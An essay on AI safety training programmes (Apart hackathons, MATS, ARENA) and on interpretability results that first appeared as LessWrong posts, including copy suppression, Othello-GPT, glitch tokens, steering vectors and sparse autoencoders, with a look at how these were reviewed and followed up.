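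Weekend hackathons are well suited to finding flaws in published work, because one clear counterexample may be enough. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates tested a method for editing facts in a language model. After they edited the model to place the Louvre in Rome, it also completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The original paper's test for side effects had missed this, so the team proposed a stricter one. Hoelscher-Obermaier later became Apart's co-director.

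Apart deliberately drops most projects. It calls letting participants go after a weekend "a feature", because they still gain experience and a report while its mentors concentrate on the most promising work. This is a reasonable way to ration mentoring, but it is less helpful to readers, who may find an abandoned entry online with no warning about its mistakes.

### Apart's events in 2025 and 2026

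In 2025, Apart Research warned that its funding would run out in June and asked for $954,800 to cover a year with eight staff. It also acknowledged that its hackathons might face "diminishing returns on novelty". The programme survived with about four full-time staff. Apart had by then added the Studio, a four-to-six-week stage where selected participants turn a weekend idea into a research proposal. It reported average costs of $12,500 for a hackathon with more than 300 people, $1,000 per Studio participant and $5,000 per fellow.

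In November 2025, Apart and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, held Apart's largest hackathon so far. It had more than 1,000 participants, 15 local groups and over $20,000 in prizes. Interpretability had by then become one of many topics at Apart's hackathons. Other events covered risks from groups of interacting AI systems or produced tasks for METR, which evaluates AI models.

A 2026 event for Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific had 17 sites and drew 216 entries on technical safety, security and governance. *Running the Bogota hub*, an account by the hub's organiser, reports that 33 people came on the first day and 25 of them submitted a report, most with no previous experience of AI safety research. The site cost about $3,430, or $104 per person, not counting the organiser's unpaid time or the judging and prizes that Apart covered centrally. The organiser, a political scientist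 who had never been to a hackathon, found that people wanted to keep working afterwards but a part-time volunteer could not give them enough support.

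## Mentorship programmes as a route into the field

Few hackathon organisers could supervise participants after the weekend ended. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, originally SERI MATS) gave new AI safety researchers an experienced mentor for several months, along with an office, housing and help getting a stipend. It first ran in winter 2021–22. The programme led to Bilal Chughtai's study of group operations and two detailed accounts of what attention heads do in language models. ARENA, a separate course, prepared people for programmes like MATS by having them reproduce known results.

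### The phases of MATS

A full MATS programme has three phases. Participants, whom MATS calls scholars, first study remotely. They then spend about ten weeks in Berkeley on a research project, meet their mentor at least once a week, and present their findings in a ten-minute talk. Some continue for almost four months more with less supervision, many of them in London. Mentors set their own admission tasks and choose their own scholars, so applicants compete for a place in a particular mentor's "stream".

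The fifth MATS programme, held in the winter of 2023 to 2024, drew 429 applicants, and 63 people took part in the research phase under about 20 mentors. The median scholar got two hours of a mentor's time each week. MATS staff called research managers also checked in regularly to find out what was holding a project up, and told the mentor. The stipend was $4,800 a month. The organisers had cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour because former scholars reported that they would have come for less, and the savings paid for about 18 extra places.

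Most streams that winter replaced the training phase with weekly discussions of AI safety strategy. Nanda kept a training phase and used it to decide whom to admit. Applicants first spent about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and sent him their progress. He chose 30 for about five weeks of remote training. For the first three weeks, they watched him do research live, heard lectures on the main techniques, worked in pairs and read papers, including the one on the indirect object circuit. They also debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful. In the last two weeks, each pair carried out a research sprint, and Nanda chose ten people for Berkeley mainly on the results. Pairs who were chosen continued their sprint projects.

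He was still using this design in August 2025, when he announced his next intake:

| | Winter 2023 to 2024 | Announced in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Application task | About 10 hours, at most 16 | About 12 hours, at most 20 |
| Remote training, ending in a two-week sprint | 30 people | About 32 people |
| Admitted to the research phase | 10 people | About 8 people |
| Research phase | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

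The sprint lets Nanda judge people by their research instead of their degrees, but about two thirds or more of the trainees are not selected. He warned applicants that some people find the competition very stressful. Jay Bailey, who made the spreadsheet for Nanda's list of problems, did the training in the winter of 2022 to 2023 and was not selected. He still thought it had helped him decide whether to pursue interpretability. By 2025, Nanda was also helping eight to ten rejected trainees from a single cohort turn their sprint projects into papers.

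Of the 33 people he admitted to his four most recent cohorts, he counted only three independent researchers, compared with nine machine-learning PhD students or recent graduates, seven undergraduates and five former software engineers.

Mentors rated the 2023 to 2024 scholars highly, though they had chosen the scholars themselves. They evaluated 56 scholars and predicted that 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, 23 could get an offer from a safety team at an AI laboratory, and nine could found a new AI safety organisation. On average, they rated the strength of their belief that a scholar should receive support to continue at 8.1 out of 10.

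Scholars reported fewer obstacles at the end of the MATS programme than at the start, but more of them named funding as one. Only a thin publication record was a more common obstacle at the end. MATS was not surprised by the rise in funding concerns, because scholars had just received a grant when they filled in the first survey. Scholars also became more confident about writing grant proposals. At the start, 69% felt unconfident about writing one, and by the end 82% felt confident.

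### A circuit for Python docstrings

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak worked under Nanda in the winter 2022 cohort. They took an idea from his list of open problems, which was to look for text that one of his toy language models predicts much better than a smaller one does. They compared his attention-only models with three and four layers on Python code. The clearest difference was in docstrings, the notes inside a function that describe its arguments:

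```
def example(load, size, files, last):
    """
    :param load: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

The next word should be "files". The four-layer model chose the right argument about 75% of the time, even when all the names were random words.

A model could predict the third name in a function's definition in several ways. It could find "size" in the first line and copy the name after it, count the lines and copy the third name, or rule out the names already used. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model used at least the first two. To isolate the first, they added extra names to the definition so that the other methods would give wrong answers. The model's accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing.

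They then used activation patching three times, replacing a different set of names with random words each time: the answer itself, the names before it in the definition, and the names in the docstring. Each set showed them where the model carried one piece of information. The main heads do the following:

| Head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | The comma after "size" in the definition | Records that "size" came just before |
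| 2.0 | "files" in the definition | Brings over that record, so "files" is marked as following "size" |
| 1.4 again | The last "param" | Acts as an induction head and finds "size", the word that followed "param" on the line above |
| 3.0 and 3.6 | The last "param" | Attend most to "files", which carries the matching record, and raise its logit |

The last two resemble the name movers in the indirect object circuit. Head 1.4 was more surprising because it does two jobs. In short test strings, it behaved like an induction head when the repeated token was "param" and attended to the last few tokens when the repeated token was a comma. In a follow-up on 5,000 ordinary texts, it showed many more attention patterns.

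"Param" also comes before "load", so a simple induction head should attend to "load" as much as to "size", but head 1.4 prefers "size". Heimersheim and Janiak expected the model to distinguish the two words using its positional embeddings, which encode each token's position. Swapping these embeddings between the words hardly changed head 1.4's behaviour, but swapping head 0.4's attention pattern at the same two words reversed head 1.4's preference. Head 0.4 spreads its attention almost evenly over all the preceding tokens, so the share that goes to the first token shrinks as the text gets longer. Later heads can use that share as a measure of position in the text.

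To test the whole explanation, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight heads and replaced the output of every other head with its output on altered text. The reduced model was right 42% of the time, 25 percentage points better than guessing, compared with 39 points for the full model. Adding three more heads raised its accuracy to 58%, slightly above the full model's. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some heads were reducing accuracy on the task. Heimersheim and Janiak estimated that the circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance and said they had left many leads unexplored.

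Their choice of task also turned out to be partly luck. The circuit seems to need only three layers, and they later found that three-layer models with MLP layers could do the task.

### One head across ordinary text

Head 1.4 shows the danger of naming a head after its role in one task. In the summer 2023 cohort, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing tried to describe the role of head 10.7 of GPT-2 small across all the text the model processes. Nanda later cited this head, a negative name mover, in his debate with Redwood. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues call its main role copy suppression.

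In their example, "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves "war" as the more likely answer. In the indirect object task, the name movers predict a name that is already in the sentence, so the head suppresses it even though it is correct.

The team first studied the head on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. In 80% of the sample, all three steps took place: the model was predicting a word from earlier in the text, the head attended to that word, and the word was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

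They then examined the weights, which do not depend on a choice of texts. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "that". They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it would attend most strongly to an earlier copy of the same token.

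The final test removed everything the head does apart from copy suppression. At each position, the team kept only what the head read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and replaced the rest with averages. From what was left, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token the head was reading. They scored the result as

share explained = 1 − D_reduced / D_removed

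where D_removed is how far the model's predictions move when the head's direct effect on the output is replaced with its average, and D_reduced is how far they move when only copy suppression is left. Both are KL divergences, a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they match. The share came to 76.9%.

Other measures gave different answers:

| How the team measured the share explained | Result |
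|---|---|
| Change in predictions (the main result) | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, up or down | 45% |
| Change in predictions, with attention calculated only from the predicted tokens | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and a learned adjustment for each token | 61% |

The second and third rows differ because the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, so errors in opposite directions cancel out when the changes are averaged. The last two rows come from a separate test that left the head's output alone, and they show the largest gap in the explanation. The main test only filtered the head's real attention, so the explanation did not have to account for how strongly the head attends to each word. When the team tried to calculate this from the model's predictions, most of the effect disappeared. Some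 other information must help direct the head's attention, but the team did not identify it.

Head 10.7's score of 76.9% also makes the description sound more specific to that head than it is. Either half of the main test, applied alone, preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 had the highest score when the team applied both halves, so the description does fit it best.

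Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in the indirect object task. When a researcher removes the name movers, the model predicts the name less strongly and the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair to the two negative heads. The backup name movers work differently, and the team could not fully explain them. Similar copy suppression heads exist in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) used the idea to reinterpret heads that seem to favour true statements over false ones in the prompt. Strengthening these heads can also suppress correct facts, which suggests that they suppress copying in general.

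Conmy had already worked on the indirect object circuit and on ACDC, and McDougall was running ARENA, but they and Rushing still made mistakes that a mentor might help to prevent. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the project, the three recall believing for a long time that the head's attention depended mainly on the predicted token, because they had only run experiments that agreed with this. Rushing spent almost two weeks on a theory of self-repair that his results kept failing to confirm. He recommended comparing one's instincts with a mentor's when deciding whether to stop. Nanda describes his role similarly, arguing that it takes years to learn how to choose problems and when to drop them, but that a supervisor who can already do this needs little time to help.

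### A course built on known results

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the practical skills that a MATS mentor would expect. McDougall founded it and drew on several earlier courses, including Redwood's bootcamp MLAB. He writes exercises by replicating a published result, then breaking his code into steps for participants to fill in. Participants work through the exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants nearby, and end with their own project.

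McDougall and O'Rourke (2023), in *ARENA 2.0*, describe the second cohort, which met in London for six weeks in May and June 2023. By the eighth, in May and June 2026, ARENA had shortened the course and added a week on evaluations, which are tests of what a language model can or will do:

| Topic | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5 days | 1 week, optional |
| Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | 8 days | 1 week |
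| Reinforcement learning | 7 days | 1 week |
| Training large models | 4 days | No separate chapter |
| Evaluations of language models | None | 1 week |
| Final project | Remaining time | 1 week |

In the interpretability chapter, participants build a transformer and then use TransformerLens to study induction heads and the indirect object circuit. The 2023 cohort liked this chapter best and gave the structure of its material a median score of 9 out of 10, compared with 6 or less for reinforcement learning and training at scale.

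ARENA's in-person course is small, with 27 participants in autumn 2025 and 29 in early 2026. For the summer 2026 course, 571 people applied and 26 finished. Many more people use the free material, and its website had received more than 2,800 visitors by September 2023. Nanda's MATS trainees used the material heavily that year, and six of the 15 in one cohort put it among their three most helpful resources. McDougall later released *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* separately, partly for MATS scholars who did not need the whole course. In 2025, OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* taught some of the same content in two weeks.

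Working through known results suits beginners because they can check their answers, which they can't do in original research. The 2026 participants estimated that they would have needed about 9.6 weeks to cover the five-week course by themselves. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

### What happened to the alumni

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person reported working on AI capabilities. 68% of respondents had published alignment research since joining the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong.

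These figures are very uncertain because 54% of alumni did not answer the survey. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, of whom 56 are known to have been in alignment work. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it, so the true share is probably below the 78% found among respondents.

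A later figure gives some support for this. A MATS organiser has since used the programme's career data to put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs at eight to one, compared with about 35 to one among survey respondents. One would expect this gap if people in capabilities jobs had been less willing to reply, although the later figure may cover different cohorts and only one survey respondent had a capabilities job.

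MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. An unsigned analysis of its selection process reports the results, with the caveat that respondents lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. Among respondents from the fourth and fifth programmes, between 70% and 100% of each group had published something since MATS. Among those from the eighth, who had had much less time, 33% to 40% had. The employment figures are hard to interpret because 94% of the newest group are listed as working at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so the two categories must overlap almost completely.

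The analysis also wrongly concludes that alumni credit connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills. Its own table lists 32 mentions of better research or technical skills, 30 of a stronger CV and 24 of professional connections.

Even a complete survey could not show how much of this MATS caused, because the programme accepts about 15% of applicants and many of those it accepts would probably have done well elsewhere. On arrival, 24% of the 2023 to 2024 scholars expected that without MATS they would have done alignment research on their own, and another 13% with a different mentor. The problem is clearer in ARENA's 2026 cohort, where all six participants who had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when the course ended had received their offers before it began.

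Alumni's opinions give some evidence of the programme's effect. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. However, people who have just benefited from a programme may overrate it, and "possibly" covers a wide range of likelihoods. Others reported drawbacks, such as time away from a PhD or less practice in software engineering, and one felt out of place in the field afterwards. A better test would compare scholars with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Nanda's stream would suit this well, since everyone in it completes the same sprint and only about a third go on to Berkeley, although he also helps some of the others.

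### Too many people in one area

Interpretability featured in 52% of the talks at the end of the 2023 to 2024 MATS programme and filled the whole first day. Mechanistic interpretability alone accounted for 37% of the talks. Redwood had already given up on this kind of research. MATS estimated at the time that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers worldwide, so a programme of about 60 scholars could noticeably change what the field worked on.

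The organisers shared some of this concern. They called mechanistic interpretability over-represented and planned to take fewer mentors in it. They wanted more work on evaluations, control, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. They also planned an advisory board to help choose mentors. Mentors pick their own scholars, so changing the mentors is the most direct way to change the research.

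McDougall and O'Rourke acknowledged that many newcomers chose mechanistic interpretability partly because courses like theirs had made it so easy to learn. They defended its place in ARENA's syllabus because it gives quick feedback, needs little computing power or background knowledge, and has plenty of open problems. But they thought ARENA should teach other areas in equal depth. By 2026, the course gave evaluations as much time as interpretability.

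These are good reasons to teach interpretability to beginners, but weaker reasons for so many of them to make it their career, because a subject can be easy to start and still contribute little to safety. Nanda continued to supervise interpretability research, but he changed what he asked of applicants because his hopes for it had become more modest. In 2025, he preferred projects that studied a model's broad behaviour or used its internals for something practical, and he told applicants to try the obvious method first.

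## Findings that first appeared as forum posts

MATS alumni who published research most often posted it on LessWrong, and some of the field's results appeared on forums months before anyone wrote a paper about them. Four posts from December 2022 to May 2023 have had enough follow-up to compare their original claims with later tests. They concern a network trained on a board game, tokens that make language models behave abnormally, steering a model by adding a vector to its activations, and sparse autoencoders.

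### A board stored as "mine" and "yours"

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white pieces on a 64-square board, and each move changes the colour of the opposing pieces it traps in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in random legal games from only the list of moves so far. They could still recover the position of the pieces from its activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal values. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about 1.7% of the time, while linear probes, which only measure how far the activations point in fixed directions, were wrong 20.4% of the time.

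Li's team had poor results when it used linear probes to read the board state from Othello-GPT, which seemed to conflict with the assumption behind many mechanistic interpretability methods that models represent features as directions. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, posted in March 2023, showed that the model does represent the board this way. Li's team had trained its linear probes to find black and white pieces, but the model records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model predicts moves for both players, and because the rules are the same for each, this representation lets it use one method for both.

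Suppose one direction has the value +1 when a square holds the current player's piece and −1 when it holds the opponent's:

| Player to move | Piece on the square | Value along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

The value is +1 for a black piece on black's moves and −1 on white's, and the reverse for a white piece, so over a whole game colour can't be read from the value alone. To recover it, a probe has to multiply the value by another that represents whose turn it is. A linear probe can't multiply two values, but a probe with a hidden layer can do the equivalent. The linear probes could presumably still recognise empty squares. A probe that did only that and guessed the colour of every piece would be wrong about a quarter of the time, which is not far from the 20.4% error rate that Li's team measured.

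Nanda's first clue was a neuron in layer 5 that responded to a white piece on one square and a black piece on another, with the two colours reversed on every other move. He then trained separate linear probes for black's moves and white's moves. Both were almost perfectly accurate, and their directions were nearly exact opposites. He left out the first and last few moves of each game, which made his task slightly easier than the original.

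Nanda also tested whether the model uses these directions. Li's team had changed the model's internal board with a complicated optimisation repeated at several layers. Nanda reversed the sign of the activations along one square's direction after layer 4, and the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. He considered this the weakest part of the project. He had looked at only a few examples, and some needed a larger change or a change at a different layer. The model also tended to give newly legal moves a lower probability than moves that were already legal.

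The main results took about 20 hours over a weekend. Nanda described the post as a personal project, though he was no longer an independent researcher by then, since AXRP had introduced him in February as about to join DeepMind. He learned afterwards that Chris Olah had predicted a hidden linear representation and that Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, had expected a truly non-linear one. Wattenberg then helped write the paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which repeated the main claim and reported controlling the model with simple vector arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues presented it that December at BlackboxNLP, the workshop of the older interpretability community.

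A separate group, Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu, soon supported the finding in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). They cite Nanda's post and test the representation with their own method of intervention. They found that changing the representation at certain layers altered the model's next move, and that the model seemed to form and use it about halfway through. The claim about Othello-GPT is therefore well supported, but it is much weaker evidence about language models, as Nanda acknowledged, because Othello-GPT needs only a single, exact description of the board.

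### Tokens that models could not repeat

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found their result by accident during two months at MATS. They were developing a way to generate prompts that lead a model to a chosen answer, and had grouped GPT's tokens by the similarity of their embeddings. When they looked for the token nearest the centre of each group, they kept getting the same irrelevant strings, such as " TheNitromeFan" and " SolidGoldMagikarp".

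They asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it answered "distribute". An older GPT-3 model responded to such tokens with evasions, insults or unrelated words spelled out letter by letter. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, posted in February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins describe searching the whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens:

1. They asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each token and automatically discarded those it repeated correctly. A few thousand were left.
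2. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list. It failed on 374 tokens.
3. They divided the 374 into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 that merely confused the model. The second group were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

Rumbelow and Watkins tentatively suggested that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from one collection of text and trained the models on another. Some strings from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads had their own tokens but hardly appeared in training, so the models never learned what to do with them. Rumbelow and Watkins could not explain why these tokens lay near the centre of the embeddings, though in the largest GPT-2 model they tended to be as far from the centre as possible.

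*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) turned this explanation into a test that works on many models. Land and Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, looked for signs in the weights that training had rarely updated a token. In models with separate tables for input and output, they checked for small input vectors, since those of unused tokens stay small or shrink towards zero. In models with one table for both, they measured how closely the direction of each token's vector matched those of known unused tokens. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

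The method could be checked on OLMo, an open model, because its training data is public. The indicators computed from the weights closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. Testing every token confirmed 191 as under-trained, and testing only the 2% ranked highest by the indicators found 175 of them.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Tokens tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 | 999 |
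| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 | 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from its own training text | 10 | 993 |
| OLMo 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 | 993 |

These figures fit the explanation in the post. GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the same text they trained it on, and the model has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same vocabulary with different training text and has many more. GPT-J and Phi-2 likewise have more than GPT-2, whose vocabulary they use. In most of the models tested, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained.

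Land and Bartolo also narrowed the original claim. They confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although the post had described a fault in GPT-2 and GPT-3. A token that causes trouble in one model can therefore be harmless in another. Their test only measures whether a model can produce a token, so it does not explain why GPT-3 responded with insults instead of an ordinary mistake. OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT within about two weeks of the post.

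### Steering GPT-2-XL with an added vector

In May 2023, Alex Turner and several collaborators posted a way to change what GPT-2-XL writes without training it. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and saved the residual stream just before a chosen layer. They then ran it on a third prompt and added the difference between the saved values:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + c(aᵢ − bᵢ)

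Here xᵢ is the residual stream at position i on the third prompt, aᵢ and bᵢ are the values saved from the two contrasting prompts, and c sets the strength of the addition. The addition affects only the first few positions because the contrasting prompts are short. The model then finishes its calculation as usual.

The model normally continued "I hate you because" with "you're a coward". When the team added a "Love" minus "Hate" vector before layer 6 at a strength of 5, it wrote "you're a wonderful person" instead. A wedding vector made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings without making it worse at predicting other text. The wedding result is firmer evidence than the sample completions, for which the team had picked the best of three.

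The post also reported failures. The wedding vector ruined the model's writing at a strength of 100, while an anger vector still worked at 2,000, and the team did not know why. The team also warned against concluding that GPT-2-XL has a "wedding" direction, since adding the vector could produce text about weddings in many ways. Other researchers had already steered language models by adding vectors, but they had found those vectors with an optimisation procedure. Turner's team needed only ordinary runs of the model, so anyone could try a new pair of prompts in minutes. The team wrote up the work, with more systematic tests, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Two of the seven people listed on the paper were independent researchers, and a third was at MATS.

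Most later measurements concern a successor method, which Turner also worked on. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over many pairs of examples and added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Averaging should remove differences peculiar to one pair, such as an accident of wording.

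In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the averaged method on two chat models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. They varied the vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that does not. Steerability is the slope of the line when this difference is plotted against strength. A negative slope means the vector steers the model away from the behaviour.

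Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which can hide negative slopes. If a vector has a slope of +3 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, the average is +1 and the method appears to work. Tan and colleagues found that slopes varied widely for every behaviour and were negative for some questions. For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

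Some of this variation had nothing to do with the behaviour. A vector might work better when the intended answer was labelled B rather than A, or "Yes" rather than "No". Tan's team had balanced the labels when making the vectors, so balancing alone doesn't solve the problem. The vectors often still worked when the team added new instructions to the prompt, but usually less well. The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2026 thesis, the team also found that vectors carry over best when the model already shows the behaviour without steering, which is when people need them least.

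Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering vectors are unreliable. Vectors made with each of seven types of prompt worked on average, but their effects varied a great deal and they often had the wrong effect. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired examples pointed in similar directions. A behaviour that has no consistent direction in the model will therefore be hard to steer, however carefully the prompts are written. Other ways of editing a model as it runs have similar problems. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports that three methods were "extremely brittle" when moved to new models and tasks.

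### Sparse autoencoders

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022. Ordinary methods find at most one direction per dimension, so they miss some of the features in a model with superposition. Sharkey's team wanted a method that could find more, and their approach relied on only a few features being active at any one time.

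A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations x, describes it as a combination of directions from a long list called a dictionary, and tries to rebuild x from that description:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Dc

loss = |x − x̂|² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … )

Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and each number in c is how strongly that direction is active. Training adjusts M, b and D to reduce the loss. The first part of the loss penalises a poor copy of x. The second penalises activity, so the network learns to describe each input with few directions. Nothing activates if α is too high, while too low a value gives a good copy but the wrong directions.

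The team first used synthetic data, for which it knew the right answer. It chose twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, and built each data point from a few of them. It scored a dictionary by finding the closest match for each true direction and averaging the similarities. The autoencoder recovered nearly all the true directions, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised the team, which had thought a network might reconstruct the data well without finding the directions that generated it.

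The results on a real language model were much less clear. The team trained a small six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text. They had no list of the model's true features to compare with, so they tried indirect checks, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same directions. Often they did not. The team estimated, with many caveats, that a model with 256 dimensions might hold more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing the estimate because many readers had taken it too seriously.

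Conjecture kept its code private, so others rewrote it. In June 2023, forum posts described replications on synthetic data, with public code, and on small transformers. Sharkey answered the replicators' questions. Researchers elsewhere, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, had also reproduced the result on synthetic data. Sharkey then supervised a new team, whose paper appeared that September. While working on the paper, Logan Smith noticed that the original post had mistakenly divided the activity penalty by the size of the dictionary. This weakened the penalty for each active direction as the dictionary grew, which made good settings harder to find.

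*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) supplied the evidence on language models that the post had lacked. Its features scored higher on average than neurons or the directions found by other methods on an automated test of how well a short description predicts when a feature is active. The researchers could also locate the features involved in a chosen task more precisely. Anthropic published a larger study of a one-layer model in October 2023 and acknowledged the forum reports in it as independent work on the same approach. Sparse autoencoders became one of the field's most popular methods, though enthusiasm for them later declined.

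Two of the other findings offered ways to test sparse autoencoders. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, an April 2024 update, Conmy and Nanda used sparse autoencoders to split up Turner's steering vectors. A single anger feature steered GPT-2-XL better than the original anger vector, but the results for weddings were mixed. Othello-GPT was a harder test because researchers already knew what the model represents. A March 2024 forum report found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 board features. An autoencoder's dictionary may therefore lack directions that a simple probe can find.

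Sharkey guessed that the 2022 post had advanced this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. He also argued that two teams were able to build on it in parallel because Conjecture had published "quick, scrappy results" instead of waiting for a finished study.

### Speed, karma and annual reviews

The forums let people read these results long before a paper existed:

| Finding | Forum post | First release of a paper | Delay |
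|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | August 2022 | January 2023 | 5 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022 | September 2023, by a mostly new team | 9 months |
| Under-trained tokens | February 2023 | May 2024, by other researchers | 15 months |
| Othello board | March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 months |
| Steering GPT-2-XL | May 2023 | August 2023 | 3 months |

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, karma, helps determine what others see. Karma is a poor measure of how careful a post is. Among the follow-ups to the SolidGoldMagikarp post, an account of GPT-3's strange responses to the token " petertodd" had 193 points, while a post offering a mechanistic explanation of such tokens in GPT-2 had 61. The two replications of Conjecture's work had 23 and 52. Moderators also promote some posts themselves, and one who promoted the steering post said he was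 very uncertain how useful the method would be.

LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users reassess posts from an earlier year and vote on the most valuable. Voting on posts from 2022 ended in early 2024, and by then writers could say what had gone wrong, as Sharkey did about the penalty and the 100,000 figure. Journals and conferences rarely ask researchers to revisit their work in this way. But the review depends on volunteers, and a reader who finds the original post through a search may never see criticism written a year later.

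Academics cite forum posts less reliably than papers. Some do cite them, as Land and Bartolo do with Rumbelow and Watkins's SolidGoldMagikarp post and Zhang's team does with Nanda's Othello post. But MATS counts 18 citations for the SolidGoldMagikarp post (now listed there under Cooper and Watkins, because Rumbelow also uses the name Cooper), while the modular-addition paper had far more within a year.

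### What peer review added to the modular-addition study

Nanda and colleagues released their modular-addition paper on 12 January 2023. ICLR accepted it for that year's conference as an oral presentation, with the label "top 25% paper".

Nanda was unsure afterwards whether the process had been worthwhile. In his review, he guessed that conference publication accounted for some of the work's success in attracting people to the field, but probably less than half. He thought attention on Twitter had mattered much more. Publication still made the study look more legitimate and made it easier to cite.

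Nanda thought that preparing the paper had also made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, though he gave Lawrence Chan most of the credit. Chan did nearly all the work of meeting academic conventions, which Nanda found tedious. Some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. Without a collaborator like Chan, an independent researcher would have had more reason to stop at the forum post.

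### What commenters caught

The steering post started a long argument about prior work. A machine-learning researcher posting as Dan H complained that it barely discussed a December 2022 paper on task vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding differences between weights instead of activations. He said academic reviewers would have asked for a direct comparison. Another commenter agreed and argued that the team had adapted "well-explored ideas", many from research on image models, while describing them as new. Readers who only followed the forums might not realise this. One reader had already called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen.

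An odd break in the formatting led Dan H to think the post's literature review cited only two works, and a moderator pointed out the mistake. Turner replied that task vectors require training the model and his method does not, but he expanded the discussion of the task vectors paper, fixed the formatting and added headings to the literature review. The criticism improved the post within days, but nobody could require the experiment Dan H wanted. The complaint about prior work also applied to earlier posts, since Redwood had left the Stanford research on causal abstraction out of its posts on causal scrubbing.

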